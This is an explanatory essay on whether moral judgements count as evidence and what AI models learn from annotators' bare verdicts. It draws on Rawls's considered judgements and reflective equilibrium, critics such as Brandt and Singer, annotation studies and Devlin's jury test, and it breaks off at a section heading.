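# Evidence for Moral Judgements and the Use of Aggregated Human Judgements to Train AI

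## Moral judgements, reasons and evidence

A moral judgement is a claim that an act, person, rule or state of affairs is right, wrong, good, bad, permitted or required. Suppose a woman spends a year writing a novel and asks her brother what he thinks of it. He found it dull, but he tells her it is excellent because he cannot bear to hurt her. Four people hear this story, and all of them judge that the lie was wrong.

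They call it wrong for different reasons. Anna thinks he should not have lied, whatever the consequences. Ben is thinking of the savings the sister may spend on a book nobody will buy. Chloe finds the lie insulting because it treats a grown woman as too fragile for an honest opinion. Dev knows that the brother had promised to be frank. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) includes a similar case, in which someone praises a close friend's mediocre creative project. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), annotators who judge an act wrong choose among ten moral principles, four of which match these objections: veracity, harm, respectfulness and promissory fidelity (the keeping of promises).

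Many datasets have no field for such a choice. Their builders ask only whether the act was wrong or acceptable, so the record contains a description of the lie, the word "wrong" and perhaps a count of four to none. *Scruples* (2020), a collection of ethical judgements about real-life anecdotes, includes an entry of this kind. Five online workers compared telling a mother and grandmother to try to keep their toddler quiet in a library with putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs, and all five judged the request for quiet less ethical. The entry contains only the two actions, the winning label and the score, so readers can't tell why the workers made that judgement.

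Are the four verdicts on the brother evidence that his lie was wrong, that people in general think it was, or only that these four people do? And what does an AI system learn when researchers train it on many such verdicts? Philosophers were arguing about how much weight moral judgements have as evidence long before anyone trained machines on them. Some hold that a carefully formed judgement has weight by itself, especially if it is what John Rawls called a considered judgement, one made under conditions that favour getting it right. Others hold that a judgement has no weight until the person who makes it gives reasons for it.

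A conviction is a moral judgement that someone sincerely holds, whether or not they can say why. A verdict is a moral judgement recorded without reasons, such as the single word "wrong". A stated reason is a consideration that someone offers in support of a judgement. Anna has a conviction and a stated reason, but the dataset contains only her verdict. An annotator in a hurry may give a verdict without having any conviction about the case.

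### Three senses of "reason"

The question "Why did Ben call the lie wrong?" can be about what went on in Ben's mind, the reasons he would give, or the lie itself. Philosophers usually draw similar distinctions for actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. She is faithful, so nothing justifies the killing, and Othello has no normative reason for it. His motivating reason, the consideration he thinks favours killing her, is her supposed infidelity. The explanatory reason is a fact about Othello, that he believes she is unfaithful.

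The cause of a judgement, the reason someone states for it and the consideration that would justify it can similarly differ. Suppose that Ben caught his own brother in a lie last week and is still angry. His anger may have caused his judgement, though he does not mention it and may not have noticed it. When someone asks for his reason, he talks about the sister's savings. The consideration that would justify the judgement, if there is one, may be different from both, for instance that the lie took away a decision that was the sister's to make.

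Sometimes all of these coincide. The encyclopedia entry imagines a government that taxes sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity, which may also be a good reason for the tax. In a variant, some members of the government own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. A minister who was moved by his shares but talked about child obesity would be stating a good reason, perhaps sincerely, that was not his motive. So a stated reason can justify an action without explaining why it was taken, or the other way round. The same caution applies to AI models. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* compares the grounds that people and models express, and warns that the comparison is not evidence that a model's stated rationale caused its output.

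Reasons also have weights. If a joke is funny, that is a reason to tell it, and if it will embarrass someone, that is a reason not to. Philosophers call these pro tanto reasons, meaning that each counts to some extent but a stronger reason can override it. The brother had a pro tanto reason to lie, since the truth would hurt. Anyone who says "wrong" presumably thinks a stronger reason outweighed it, but we can't tell from the verdict what that reason was or how much stronger it was.

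### Evidence and justification

A consideration can justify an act or a belief about the act. A stranger who has heard only that a sensible friend of the family condemned the brother's lie may have good reason to believe that the lie was wrong, even though the friend's opinion did not make it wrong. When philosophers ask whether a conviction is evidence, they are asking about the justification of belief. Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, argued that how justified a belief is depends on the quality of the believer's evidence, and many others have taken this view as their starting point.

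Gardiner (2021), in *Evidence*, includes assertions and beliefs among the things that may count as evidence in this sense, along with facts, objects and experiences. Both Ben's conviction and the answer he gives a researcher could therefore qualify. The word "evidence" does sound empirical, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evidence* acknowledges that some people would more naturally speak of a "reason to believe" a philosophical thesis. Some of the resistance to talk of moral evidence may be only a preference about wording.

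The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) distinguishes indicator evidence from normative evidence. Indicator evidence is a reliable sign of something, as smoke is of fire and Koplik spots are of measles. The spots were a sign of measles before any doctor knew it. Normative evidence makes it more reasonable for a particular person to believe something, and it depends on what that person already knows. Someone who has never heard of the link between the spots and measles would be unreasonable to conclude from the spots that a child has the disease.

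A common way to make the idea exact uses probability. Where H is a hypothesis and E an observation,

E is evidence for H if and only if P(H | E) > P(H),

that is, if H is more probable given E than it was without E. Provided that H is neither certain nor impossible to begin with, this comes to the same thing as P(E | H) > P(E | not-H). Let E be the four verdicts of "wrong" and H the claim that the lie was wrong. The verdicts are then evidence for H only if people are likelier to condemn such a lie when it is wrong than when it is not. If they would condemn it just as readily either way, say because their parents always scolded them for fibbing, then four verdicts leave the probability of H where it was, and so would four million.

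Peter Achinstein objected to the definition on the grounds that news that Mark Spitz, the Olympic champion, has gone swimming raises the probability that he has drowned but is hardly evidence that he has. Even on this permissive definition, someone has to show that a sign is linked to what it is supposed to indicate. Medical researchers could do this for spots and measles by examining patients for each separately. There is no separate examination for moral wrongness that all parties accept, and much of the philosophical dispute is about whether convictions can be signs of anything when nobody can check them in that way.

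New evidence can also weaken existing evidence. Learning that Ben had quarrelled with his own brother would be an undercutting defeater, because it would weaken the connection between his verdict and what the verdict was supposed to show, without suggesting that the lie was acceptable. A careful person's judgement that the lie was a kindness would be a rebutting defeater, because it would directly support the opposite conclusion. A researcher whose only record of Ben's verdict is the word "wrong" can look for contrary judgements but is unlikely to learn about the quarrel.

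The value of another person's opinion as evidence can depend on what one already knows. If a competent meteorologist studies the data and forecasts rain, someone without the data has good reason to expect rain, because the forecast stands in for measurements they cannot read. It is much less clear how a second meteorologist who has already studied the same data should respond. If she counts her colleague's opinion as a further reason to expect rain, she may be counting the data twice. Ben's verdict raises the same difficulty. For a stranger who knows nothing about the novel, it may stand in for considerations that Ben has seen. Anna already knows the whole story, so she would need to hear Ben's reasons to find out whether his verdict adds anything.

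### Descriptive and normative claims

"Most people think that the brother's lie was wrong" is a descriptive claim about what people judge to be right or wrong, while "The brother's lie was wrong" is a normative claim about what is right or wrong. Either could be true and the other false. If nine in ten people surveyed condemned the lie, that would be strong evidence for the descriptive claim, but someone who thought the lie was a kindness could accept the result without contradiction. Similarly, a sound argument that the lie was wrong would be poor evidence that most people think so, because they may never have come across the argument.

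The classic text on the is-ought gap is a paragraph in David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, where Hume complains that writers on morality move from sentences with "is" to sentences with "ought" without explaining the step. Pigden's *Hume on Is and Ought* treats this as a claim about deduction, that nobody can deduce an "ought" from an "is". Hume's meaning is disputed. The Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy (2017) ranks the paragraph among the most cited and most controversial in the book, and First Things' *Ought and Is* lists several different slogans that people use for the principle, including one about normative and factual claims.

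But something can be evidence for a claim without entailing it, as smoke is evidence of fire. So Hume's point, if it is sound, leaves open whether a survey could be evidence that the lie was wrong. It does mean that using the survey as evidence requires a further premise, such as that people tend to be right about lies of this sort, which the survey itself cannot establish.

Normative claims are also a broader class than moral ones. Etiquette requires people to shake hands at a first meeting in some countries and to kiss on both cheeks in others, but these rules about what one ought to do have little to do with morality. An annotator who marks the brother's lie as "wrong" might mean only that it was foolish, because the sister was bound to find out. To separate such cases, *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of options, one better than the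 other, where the difference may be moral, merely descriptive, or a matter of prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or good reasoning. The researchers checked their own sorting by having five people rate every pair. Among other conditions, they kept a pair only if at least four people picked the intended better option and at least four assigned the pair to the intended class.

### How a model learns from labelled examples

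Most AI systems that give moral verdicts learned from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. One of them is Delphi, a 2021 research system that answers moral questions put in everyday language. The model underlying such a system is a neural network, which consists of many simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that training algorithms adjust these weights when the model makes mistakes.

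In supervised training, every example comes with an answer. TDWI's *What Is Ground Truth?* (2026), a primer for people who work with data, describes the procedure as a loop of prediction, comparison and adjustment. For the brother's lie, the input is a sentence or two describing it. The model computes a probability for each permitted answer, say 0.3 for "wrong" and 0.7 for "acceptable". Because the recorded answer is "wrong", the algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise the probability of "wrong", then moves on to the next example. After many thousands of rounds, the researchers test the model on examples they held back and count how often its answer matches the recorded one.

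The answer attached to an example is its label. The person who supplied it, often a paid online worker, is an annotator. The reference answers as a body are the ground truth, and they can have several origins: a textbook glossary's entry on *ground truth* mentions sensor readings and simulations as well as labelling by people. If an annotator labels a photograph of a cat as a dog, somebody can look again, or in principle go and find the cat. A moral dataset rarely offers anything to go and find. In *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset, one online worker writes an example and gives it a label, three or four others say whether the label suits the example, and a majority vote fixes the final answer. To say that a model is 90 per cent accurate on such a dataset is to say that it matches the final labels nine times in ten. (Some systems learn instead through a reward model, which researchers fit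 to people's comparisons between answers.)

What a label means depends on the question the annotator was answering. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) made up simple codes for office clothing, school meals, pets in apartment buildings and online comments. They asked some participants only whether certain features were present, such as whether a meal was high in sugar, and counted any listed feature as a violation. Other participants saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. Each group supplied 20 labels for each of 2,000 items per code. Participants who saw the rule were on average less likely to find a violation, even though the rule referred only to those features. For meals and pets, the gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points. The study examined how people apply a given rule, not whether the rule is good, but its results are a problem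 for anyone who hopes to reuse factual labels as judgements.

The instructions given to annotators also affect how much they agree. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes datasets that survey what annotators believe from datasets whose annotators apply one belief set out in the guidelines. In its experiment, three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. Those asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful agreed with one another 73.9 per cent of the time on average. Agreement was 72.5 per cent in the group given only a short definition of hate speech, and 93.7 per cent in the group given detailed guidelines. High agreement in a dataset may therefore come from the guidelines rather than from any consensus the annotators already shared. Röttger and colleagues also point out that when the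 aim is to survey beliefs, a single majority label hides the disagreement the survey was meant to find.

Matching the labels does not show what a model has learned. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for appropriate reasons. Training on verdicts rewards performance. The brother's lie leads to the same adjustment whether the annotators objected to the deceit, the wasted savings, the insult or the broken promise, because the label does not include their reasons. Those reasons matter when the case changes. Suppose the sister is ninety, writes for her own amusement and will never spend a penny on the book. Ben would now accept the lie, but Anna would still object. If the training data contains the original case, labelled "wrong", but no labelled case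 like the new one, the model has no information about which of them to follow.

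## Considered judgements as the data of ethics

Someone who has judged only the original case of the brother's lie needs a principle to judge the case of the ninety-year-old novelist. Some philosophers have tried to derive moral principles from definitions, and others from truths they took to be self-evident. John Rawls proposed looking for them in judgements that sensible people already make. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he asked whether there is a reasonable method for deciding which of several competing interests should come first. His method has four stages: choosing the judges, choosing among their judgements, finding principles that fit the chosen judgements, and testing those principles.

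Rawls took as his model inductive logic, the study of how far evidence supports a theory. People judged some theories to be better supported than others long before anyone wrote down rules for doing so. Logicians can look for the rules by studying these judgements, then apply the rules where people are unsure. Rawls thought that ethics could proceed in the same way, and that whether morality is objective depends on whether such a method exists. Discovering that emotions cause moral judgements, or that moral codes differ around the world, would not settle whether morality is objective.

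### Competent judges

Suppose the brother's lie really happened. His sister has found out, he insists he was entitled to spare himself a painful conversation, and they ask a neighbour, Ruth, who is right. For Rawls, Ruth's opinion counts only if she is a competent moral judge, someone who has four traits to a sufficient degree.

She needs only normal intelligence, because Rawls assumed that ordinary people, as well as brilliant ones, have moral insight. She must know what an average intelligent person knows about the world, as well as the facts of this case. She must also be reasonable, which for Rawls means that she uses inductive logic to decide what to believe, tends to look for reasons for and against each course of action, reconsiders her opinions when someone offers new evidence or reasons, and tries to allow for her own prejudices. Finally, she must have sympathetic knowledge of the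 interests in conflict. If Ruth has never written anything, she has to imagine what a year's work means to the person who did it, and she may not judge its worth by her own indifference to novels. She has to give each side's interest the care she would give it if it were hers.

None of these traits concerns Ruth's moral opinions. Rawls left opinions out on purpose, because he wanted to support a principle by showing that competent judges seem to decide cases in line with it. If he had defined competent judges as people who accept the principle, their agreement would have followed from the definition and given the principle no support. So he picked traits that help people gain knowledge in general. He contrasted them with the criteria of an ideology, which reserves moral authority for a race, class or institution on grounds with no known connection to knowledge. He admitted that the traits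 are vague, but people look for much the same ones when they want someone impartial to settle a dispute.

### Seven conditions on a judgement

Even a competent judge can go wrong when she is frightened or has heard only one side. Rawls therefore counted only some of a competent judge's judgements. A considered judgement, as he defined it in 1951, meets seven conditions:

1. The judge is safe from the foreseeable consequences of the judgement. Nobody will punish Ruth for siding with the brother.
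2. The judge does not stand to gain from it personally.
3. The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably not an especially hard one and of a kind that is likely to come up in ordinary life.
4. The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to put their side.
5. The judge feels certain of the judgement. Rawls called this certitude, to distinguish it from certainty, which is a logical relation between a proposition and the evidence for it.
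6. The judgement is stable, in that competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way.
7. The judgement is intuitive with respect to ethical principles, in that the judge has not reached it by consciously and systematically applying them.

Most of these conditions remove a familiar source of error, such as fear, self-interest or ignorance. Rawls required certitude for a more practical reason. He thought it more useful to study judgements that people feel to be correct than judgements that seem confused even to those who make them.

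Rawls required a real conflict, which excluded every judgement about a hypothetical case. Anna, Ben, Chloe and Dev were responding to a story, so none of their verdicts would qualify. Most of the judgements about imaginary runaway trolleys that philosophers now use to test theories would not qualify either. Rawls wanted to start from problems that people knew and had been able to think about.

Under the stability condition, a judgement counts as considered only if competent judges agree on it. If a third of them sided with the sister, a third with her brother and the rest could not decide, none of their judgements on the case would count. Rawls's reason was that it seems unreasonable to be confident in a judgement when competent people disagree about it. The agreement must be among competent judges who have looked into the facts and have nothing to gain, so a poll of passers-by would not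 establish it.

### Judgements without reasons

Rawls called a judgement "intuitive" if it was not worked out from a system of ethical principles. Ruth's judgement would fail this last condition if she were a utilitarian who reached it by adding up the happiness on each side. It can still be intuitive if she spends a week on the case, thinks through the effects of deciding either way and relies on a common-sense rule, such as that people ought to keep their promises.

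The restriction is needed to avoid a second kind of circularity. Suppose a philosopher wants to test the principle that an act is wrong if some alternative would have produced more happiness. She collects a hundred judgements from people who decided each case by applying that principle. If they applied it correctly, it will match all hundred judgements, but so would any other principle tested this way, however bad. Judgements can count for or against a principle only if the people who made them did not use it to decide. For the same reason, labels from annotators who follow detailed guidelines, as in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, cannot show that the guidelines are right, however closely the annotators agree.

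Rawls writes out the typical form of a considered judgement as a list of the facts of the case and the competing interests, followed by a decision about which interest should come first. He says it "does not provide any reasons for the decision". Written down, Ruth's considered judgement would look much like an annotator's verdict with a description of the case attached.

Yet Ruth had to be a person who looks for reasons on both sides, and she had to hear from both the brother and the sister. Rawls trusted her judgement on the assumption that reasons played a part in how she reached it, but he did not ask her to state them. He meant the justification to come from the principles. So two judges who condemned the lie for different reasons would contribute the same item of data.

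### Explication

Once the judgements are in, the philosopher looks for an explication of them. This is a set of principles that any competent person could apply, intelligently and consistently, to the same cases and thereby reach the same judgements. If c₁, c₂, …, cₙ are the cases, J(cᵢ) is the considered judgement on case i and P(cᵢ) is the judgement that the principles yield, then P is a satisfactory explication of those judgements when

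P(cᵢ) = J(cᵢ) for every i from 1 to n.

The only way to show that an explication is unsatisfactory is to find a considered judgement that it contradicts or a case on which it yields no judgement.

Rawls distinguished explication from an analysis of what "wrong" means or what people intend when they use the word, and from a theory of what causes their judgements. Ruth may have condemned the lie because her own brother once deceived her. Rawls would consider that interesting but irrelevant to the explication, which only has to contain principles that *could* have led her to the same judgement if she had adopted them.

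A long list of the cases with an answer next to each would satisfy the equation above but would be useless. Rawls therefore required principles, stated in ordinary language, that an average competent person could understand. He also wanted as few as possible, since having a separate principle for each case gains nothing. A neural network that reproduced every judgement would not be an explication in this sense unless somebody could extract such principles from its weights. Even so, the researchers who built Delphi later appealed to Rawls's paper to support their approach.

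Rawls offered seven principles of justice as a first attempt and applied two of them to freedom of thought. Under the first, nobody may deny one person's claim for the sake of another's unless there is good evidence that satisfying the one would directly and substantially interfere with the other. The Inquisition defended its treatment of heretics by arguing that their teaching increased the number of the damned. It had no evidence for this that inductive logic would accept, so its proceedings were unjust under this principle. Under the second, nobody may deny a claim for any reason except that satisfying it would interfere with another claim. An institution that punished people for believing anything without evidence would therefore be unjust, because such beliefs need not affect anyone else. Together, the two principles imply that people may believe what they see fit, but not at the peril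 of others. Few of Rawls's readers would have disputed this rule, so the example illustrates how explication works but is not a demanding test of the principles.

### From principles that fit to principles that justify

A perfect explication would describe how competent people judge, but Rawls wanted principles that people ought to use. He proposed four tests of whether a principle is justifiable.

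If a principle belongs to a comprehensive explication, that is already some reason to accept it, because considered judgements come from the people and circumstances most favourable to getting things right. Rawls also expected individual quirks to cancel out across many judges and cases. Nobody would have the same confidence in principles that fit the judgements of people under duress. The next test is whether competent judges come to accept the principle after criticising it in open discussion and comparing it with their own judgements. A principle should also answer unsettled questions, such as how to justify punishment, in ways that nearly all competent judges find acceptable. Rawls compared this to a scientific theory's ability to predict facts unknown when it was proposed.

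The last test applies when a principle conflicts with some of the considered judgements. The principle passes if competent judges keep it and withdraw the conflicting judgements. For example, people often think worse of someone's character because of a trait he would have had even if he had chosen otherwise. When somebody points out that this conflicts with the rule against blaming people for such traits, they frequently withdraw the judgement and keep the rule. Rawls thought it desirable, though not essential, to be able to explain the mistaken judgement, for instance by tracing it to a false belief or a narrow bias.

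Reasons therefore come back into the procedure at this stage, because a judge can hardly weigh a principle in open discussion without offering and hearing them. A person also needs reasons to defend a decision. If Ruth is asked to justify siding with the sister, she should first show that her decision follows from principles of justice, and then that those principles pass the tests. If someone still presses her, she should explain why the considered judgements of competent people deserve more trust than those of the ignorant or terrified. In the 1951 account, a judgement can support a principle without a stated reason, but the person who made it cannot justify it without principles.

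Rawls expected critics to object that a decision defended this way would still not be justified. He answered that they were probably hoping to deduce it from some self-evident truth, and that nobody can justify the rules of inductive logic to that standard either. The comparison rests on his stated assumption that people have a capacity for knowing right and wrong, just as they have one for knowing true and false.

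### Revising judgements to fit principles

Twenty years later, in *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) kept the idea of a considered judgement but changed what it was for. He set aside judgements that people make with hesitation, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain, and kept those of people who have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. This shorter definition omits the requirements that the case be real, that other competent judges agree and that the judge make no conscious use of principles. The panel of judges also has little role. For the purposes of the book, Rawls wrote, "the views of the reader and the author are the only ones that count".

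He also asked more of the principles, which should now lead us to make our judgements "with their supporting reasons". Suppose that Chloe condemns the brother's lie because it insults his sister, and someone proposes a principle that condemns it because it might cost her money. The principle fits Chloe's judgement on this case by the 1951 standard, but by the 1971 standard it misdescribes her sense of justice because it matches her verdict and not her reason.

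Rawls did not treat even careful judgements as fixed, because they may be distorted, though he thought some came close. He wrote that we are confident that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, and he called these convictions provisional fixed points that any acceptable theory has to fit. We are much less sure how wealth should be distributed, so we may look to a theory for guidance there. His own theory used a thought experiment, the original position, in which people choose principles for their society without knowing whether they will be rich or poor in it. If the chosen principles conflict with our considered judgements, we can change the description of the original position or withdraw the judgements. By going back and forth, we may reach a state in which principles and judgements agree, which Rawls called reflective equilibrium. A new argument or a troublesome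 case can later upset it.

The 1951 paper already allowed a principle to override a considered judgement, but only as the last test of a principle that had gained support in other ways. In 1971, revising principles and judgements to fit each other became the method itself. By this method, the best account of someone's sense of justice is the one that matches her judgements after she has examined rival theories and revised her views, even if it matched fewer of her original judgements.

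Anna might revise her opinions about lying in this way. She starts with the principle that lying is always wrong, which fits her judgements about the brother and about the ninety-year-old novelist. Someone then asks her about a woman who is hiding a neighbour from a violent husband and tells him she has not seen his wife. Anna is sure that the woman acts rightly, and she trusts this judgement more than her principle. She therefore adopts a narrower principle, that a lie is wrong if and only if it interferes with a decision that the person lied to has a right to make. The brother's lie is still wrong, because the sister has the right to decide whether to publish the novel. Lying to the husband is permissible, because he has no right to decide to go after his wife.

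But the ninety-year-old writes for her own amusement and has nothing to decide, so the new principle permits the lie to her, which Anna had condemned. Anna wonders why she was so sure, remembers that her parents punished every fib alike, and finds that she can accept the lie. She withdraws the judgement and keeps the principle. She has now revised both a principle and a judgement to bring them into line with each other, and for the moment all her principles and judgements agree. If Chloe's thought that it is insulting to protect a grown woman from an honest opinion had struck her, she might instead have kept the judgement and changed the principle again.

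### Narrow and wide equilibrium

Rawls noticed that the result depends on how much a person considers. If Anna looks only at principles that roughly match what she already thinks, she will do little more than make her opinions more consistent. If she studies every plausible principle and all the philosophical arguments for each, her views may change radically. Rawls said moral philosophy is concerned with the second kind of equilibrium, though he doubted that anyone could fully reach it. In practice, he compared his own theory with a few traditional rivals.

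Norman Daniels developed the distinction between narrow and wide reflective equilibrium in a 1979 paper, and philosophers now usually follow his version. A narrow reflective equilibrium is a fit between a person's considered judgements at a given time and a set of principles that systematises them. A wide reflective equilibrium adds background theories, for instance about what a person is, how societies work or what role morality plays in them. These theories help the person choose between rival principles.

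Daniels required that the background theories in (c) support the principles on grounds at least partly separate from the judgements in (a). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls this condition the independence constraint. Suppose Anna defends her new principle with a theory that adults need accurate information to run their own lives. The principle gains support if she has evidence for the theory from psychology, or from what happens to people when others hide the truth from them. But if she believes the theory only because she thinks the brother's lie was wrong, she is using one judgement twice, much as the second meteorologist might count the same measurements twice.

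Philosophers also disagree about which judgements should enter the process. Rawls discarded hesitant ones. Joseph Raz objected that lack of confidence in a judgement makes it more likely to be rejected later but is no reason to ignore it from the start. The encyclopedia entry describes a man with far-right commitments who still feels some pull towards equality and liberty, though without much confidence. If he discards those faint judgements at the outset, he loses what might have changed his mind. Carl Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, likewise argues that many weakly held judgements could together outweigh a strong one, and that it would be bizarre to give them no weight. Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, would abandon Rawls's entry conditions altogether, because they think the method becomes stronger if people find and correct distorted judgements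 as part of the process.

Others have returned to something like the 1951 requirement that judgements be free of theory. A philosopher who has defended a principle for years may no longer be able to judge cases without it. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?*, proposes public opinion as a source of considered judgements about cases, because members of the public are less likely to be committed to principles that could taint their judgements. The philosopher uses these judgements to check a theory, but still does the adjusting and may reject what the public thinks. The proposal does not involve counting judgements to choose between theories.

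### The credibility objection

Richard Brandt, R. M. Hare and Peter Singer doubted that considered judgements deserved any of this attention. People can make a set of beliefs fit together without making any of them true, as the author of a well-plotted novel does. The objection can be set out in steps:

1. Agreement among beliefs supports them only if at least some of them have some credibility apart from the agreement.
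2. We have no reason to think that a moral judgement has such credibility merely because someone holds it firmly and in favourable conditions.
3. Reflective equilibrium starts from judgements of this kind and makes them agree with principles and with one another.
4. So we have no reason to think that judgements and principles in equilibrium have any support.

The definition of evidence in terms of probability helps to show why the first step is plausible. Let r be how many times likelier people are to hold a certain conviction if a principle is correct than if it is not. Suppose that there are n such convictions with the same r, and that they are independent of one another once it is settled whether the principle is correct. Then

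odds that the principle is correct, given the convictions = odds beforehand × rⁿ.

If r is 1, the odds stay the same however many convictions fit the principle, but if r is 1.1, twenty independent convictions multiply the odds by about 6.7. Many convictions with a little initial credibility can therefore together give a principle considerable support, though they add less if they share a common origin, because they are then not independent.

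Brandt objected to the second step. He complained that nobody had given a reason to think that "initial credence levels, for a person, correspond to credibilities". How strongly someone believes something can differ from how much it deserves belief. Both Brandt and Hare suspected that many considered judgements were prejudices, and a prejudice can meet all of Rawls's conditions. For example, a slave-owner's son with no slaves of his own might be calm, well informed about the case and certain that slavery was just.

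Singer had a more specific suspicion about our reluctance to kill at close quarters. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Brain-imaging work by Joshua Greene and colleagues found more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered cases like the footbridge. Singer suggested that we inherited this stronger response from ancestors who could kill at close quarters but not by means like diverting a trolley. He argued that the age of a method of killing has no moral importance, so we should not let the response shape our theories. His argument was an undercutting defeater, like the discovery of Ben's quarrel with his brother.

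### Replies by Daniels and Scanlon

Daniels accepted that observation reports seem to have an advantage over moral judgements. When someone says that she sees a cat, we can explain why people with normal eyesight in good light tend to be right about cats. We have no comparable account of why people tend to be right about whether a lie is wrong. But the explanation for cats came from optics and physiology, which people developed by relying on their eyes. He argued that it is premature to demand such an account for moral judgements before anyone has a developed moral theory. A successful wide equilibrium might eventually include a background theory of when moral judgements are reliable. He concluded that the objection was either a claim about who bears the burden of proof or a general complaint against coherence theories of justification, which would be no special problem for ethics.

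In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Daniels argues that the lack of credentials is an advantage. Traditional intuitionists have to explain how some moral beliefs can be justified directly, perhaps by a special moral faculty. Advocates of reflective equilibrium don't need such an explanation, because even the judgements they treat as fixed points remain open to revision.

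This answers the charge that wide equilibrium treats intuitions as infallible, but it only partly answers Brandt's complaint, because being willing to give up a belief does not make it more likely to be true. The comparison with eyesight is also incomplete, since a person can check what she sees by walking over and touching the cat. Daniels showed that someone might still supply the missing account of reliability. Until someone does, a critic can reasonably say that r may be 1. *Intuitionism, Reliability and Reflective Equilibrium* concedes to Brandt that the method cannot guarantee a true theory, but defends it as the only method that leads to rational moral beliefs.

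T. M. Scanlon thought the critics had paid too much attention to where the method starts and too little to what people do when they follow it. People using the method identify their considered judgements, learn more about them and often change them when they see which principles would account for them. Someone who has done this is surely better placed than someone with contradictory opinions who has never heard an argument against them. A critic could agree, since removing contradictions is an improvement, and still doubt whether the remaining opinions are likely to be right.

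The process can at least accommodate Singer's argument. If Anna finds his explanation of the footbridge response convincing, she can include it among her background theories and give the response less weight. Singer objected that a method able to absorb every criticism was "close to vacuous". Scanlon conceded that the charge was largely correct, but he thought the method still rules out declaring a class of judgements justified in advance or leaving a class of considered judgements out of the process.

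### Starting from unreasonable judgements

Rawls's 1971 conditions for considered judgements concern how a person comes to judge and do not restrict what he judges. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath attacked this openness in 2010. They imagined someone who judges that we are morally required to kill people at random now and then. He is calm and confident and has nothing to gain, so this counts as a considered judgement. If he follows Rawls's method correctly, adjusting his other beliefs and principles around this one, he may reach an equilibrium in which he still believes random killing is a duty. It seems absurd to say that he is justified in believing it.

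An obvious fix is to admit only judgements that a person is already justified in holding. Kelly and McGrath pointed out that most of the interesting work would then happen before the method began, since we would need some other explanation of why those initial judgements were justified. Defenders of the method mostly reject this fix too, because they think we should decide what counts as a justified moral belief during the process, with all the relevant theories in view, rather than beforehand.

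Rawls's 1951 stability condition might have excluded the random killer, because it required a judgement to match those of other competent judges on similar cases. But it would also have excluded an early opponent of slavery in a society where otherwise competent people disagreed with him. By 1971 Rawls no longer required such agreement, so his method could accommodate both of them.

Some defenders concede that the killer is in equilibrium but deny that this discredits the method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a comparison with a scientist who is unshakeably committed to creationism. He may appear to follow scientific procedure and still reach unreasonable findings, yet few people would blame the procedure. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because other scientists can confront him with fossils and measurements that do not depend on his initial convictions. In ethics,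 a person's equilibrium can change only if he finds some further consideration convincing.

Scanlon answered by claiming less for equilibrium. Conscientious people may reach conflicting equilibria, as Ronald Dworkin and others had observed, and Scanlon held that we can admit that someone searched carefully without admitting that he is justified in accepting the result. We have to find out where his reasoning diverged from ours. He may have started from different judgements, considered different principles or resolved a conflict between his beliefs differently, and at each point we can ask whether he or we decided better. The random killer's consistency does not show that he did. To judge that, we would need to know why he made each decision, which we could not learn from even a complete list of his verdicts.

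## The demand that a conviction come with reasons

Rawls let a judge's verdict count towards a moral theory without asking her to explain it. The best-known argument for asking for an explanation grew out of a dispute about English criminal law. In 1957 a government committee under John Wolfenden recommended that private homosexual acts between consenting adults should no longer be a crime, because there is a realm of private morality that is "not the law's business". Patrick Devlin, a judge, agreed at first. He planned a lecture on what other changes to the criminal law the committee's principle would require, but while preparing it he decided that the principle was wrong.

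### The jury as a test of public morality

In *The Enforcement of Morals* (1959), Devlin argued that people cannot form a society unless they agree on some basic ideas of good and evil. A society may therefore use the law to protect its morality, just as it uses the law of treason to protect its government. To do so, lawmakers have to find out what the society's moral judgements are. Devlin thought that a majority opinion was not enough, but that requiring every citizen to agree was too strict. He relied instead on the reasonable man of English law, the passenger on the Clapham omnibus, and imagined him as a juror. He proposed that an act is immoral for the purposes of the law if we could expect any twelve men or women, picked at random, to agree after discussion that it is.

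Devlin warned against confusing this reasonable man with a rational one. Nobody expects him to reason about anything, and "his judgement may be largely a matter of feeling". Unless a moral judgement claims a divine source, Devlin thought, it is simply a feeling that no right-minded person could act otherwise without admitting that he was doing wrong. The feeling had to be genuine, and people had to look at the practice calmly. But if they did so and still found homosexuality so abominable a vice that its mere presence was an offence, he did not see how anyone could deny society the right to eradicate it. (He left open whether people did feel this, and later called publicly for a change in the law.)

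Devlin thought a society may defend the morality that holds it together whether or not that morality is correct. He used the jury's reaction as evidence of what that morality is, and did not claim that twelve jurors who agree are probably right. His most interesting critic argued that the reaction may be poor evidence even of what the society's morality is.

### What makes a view a moral position

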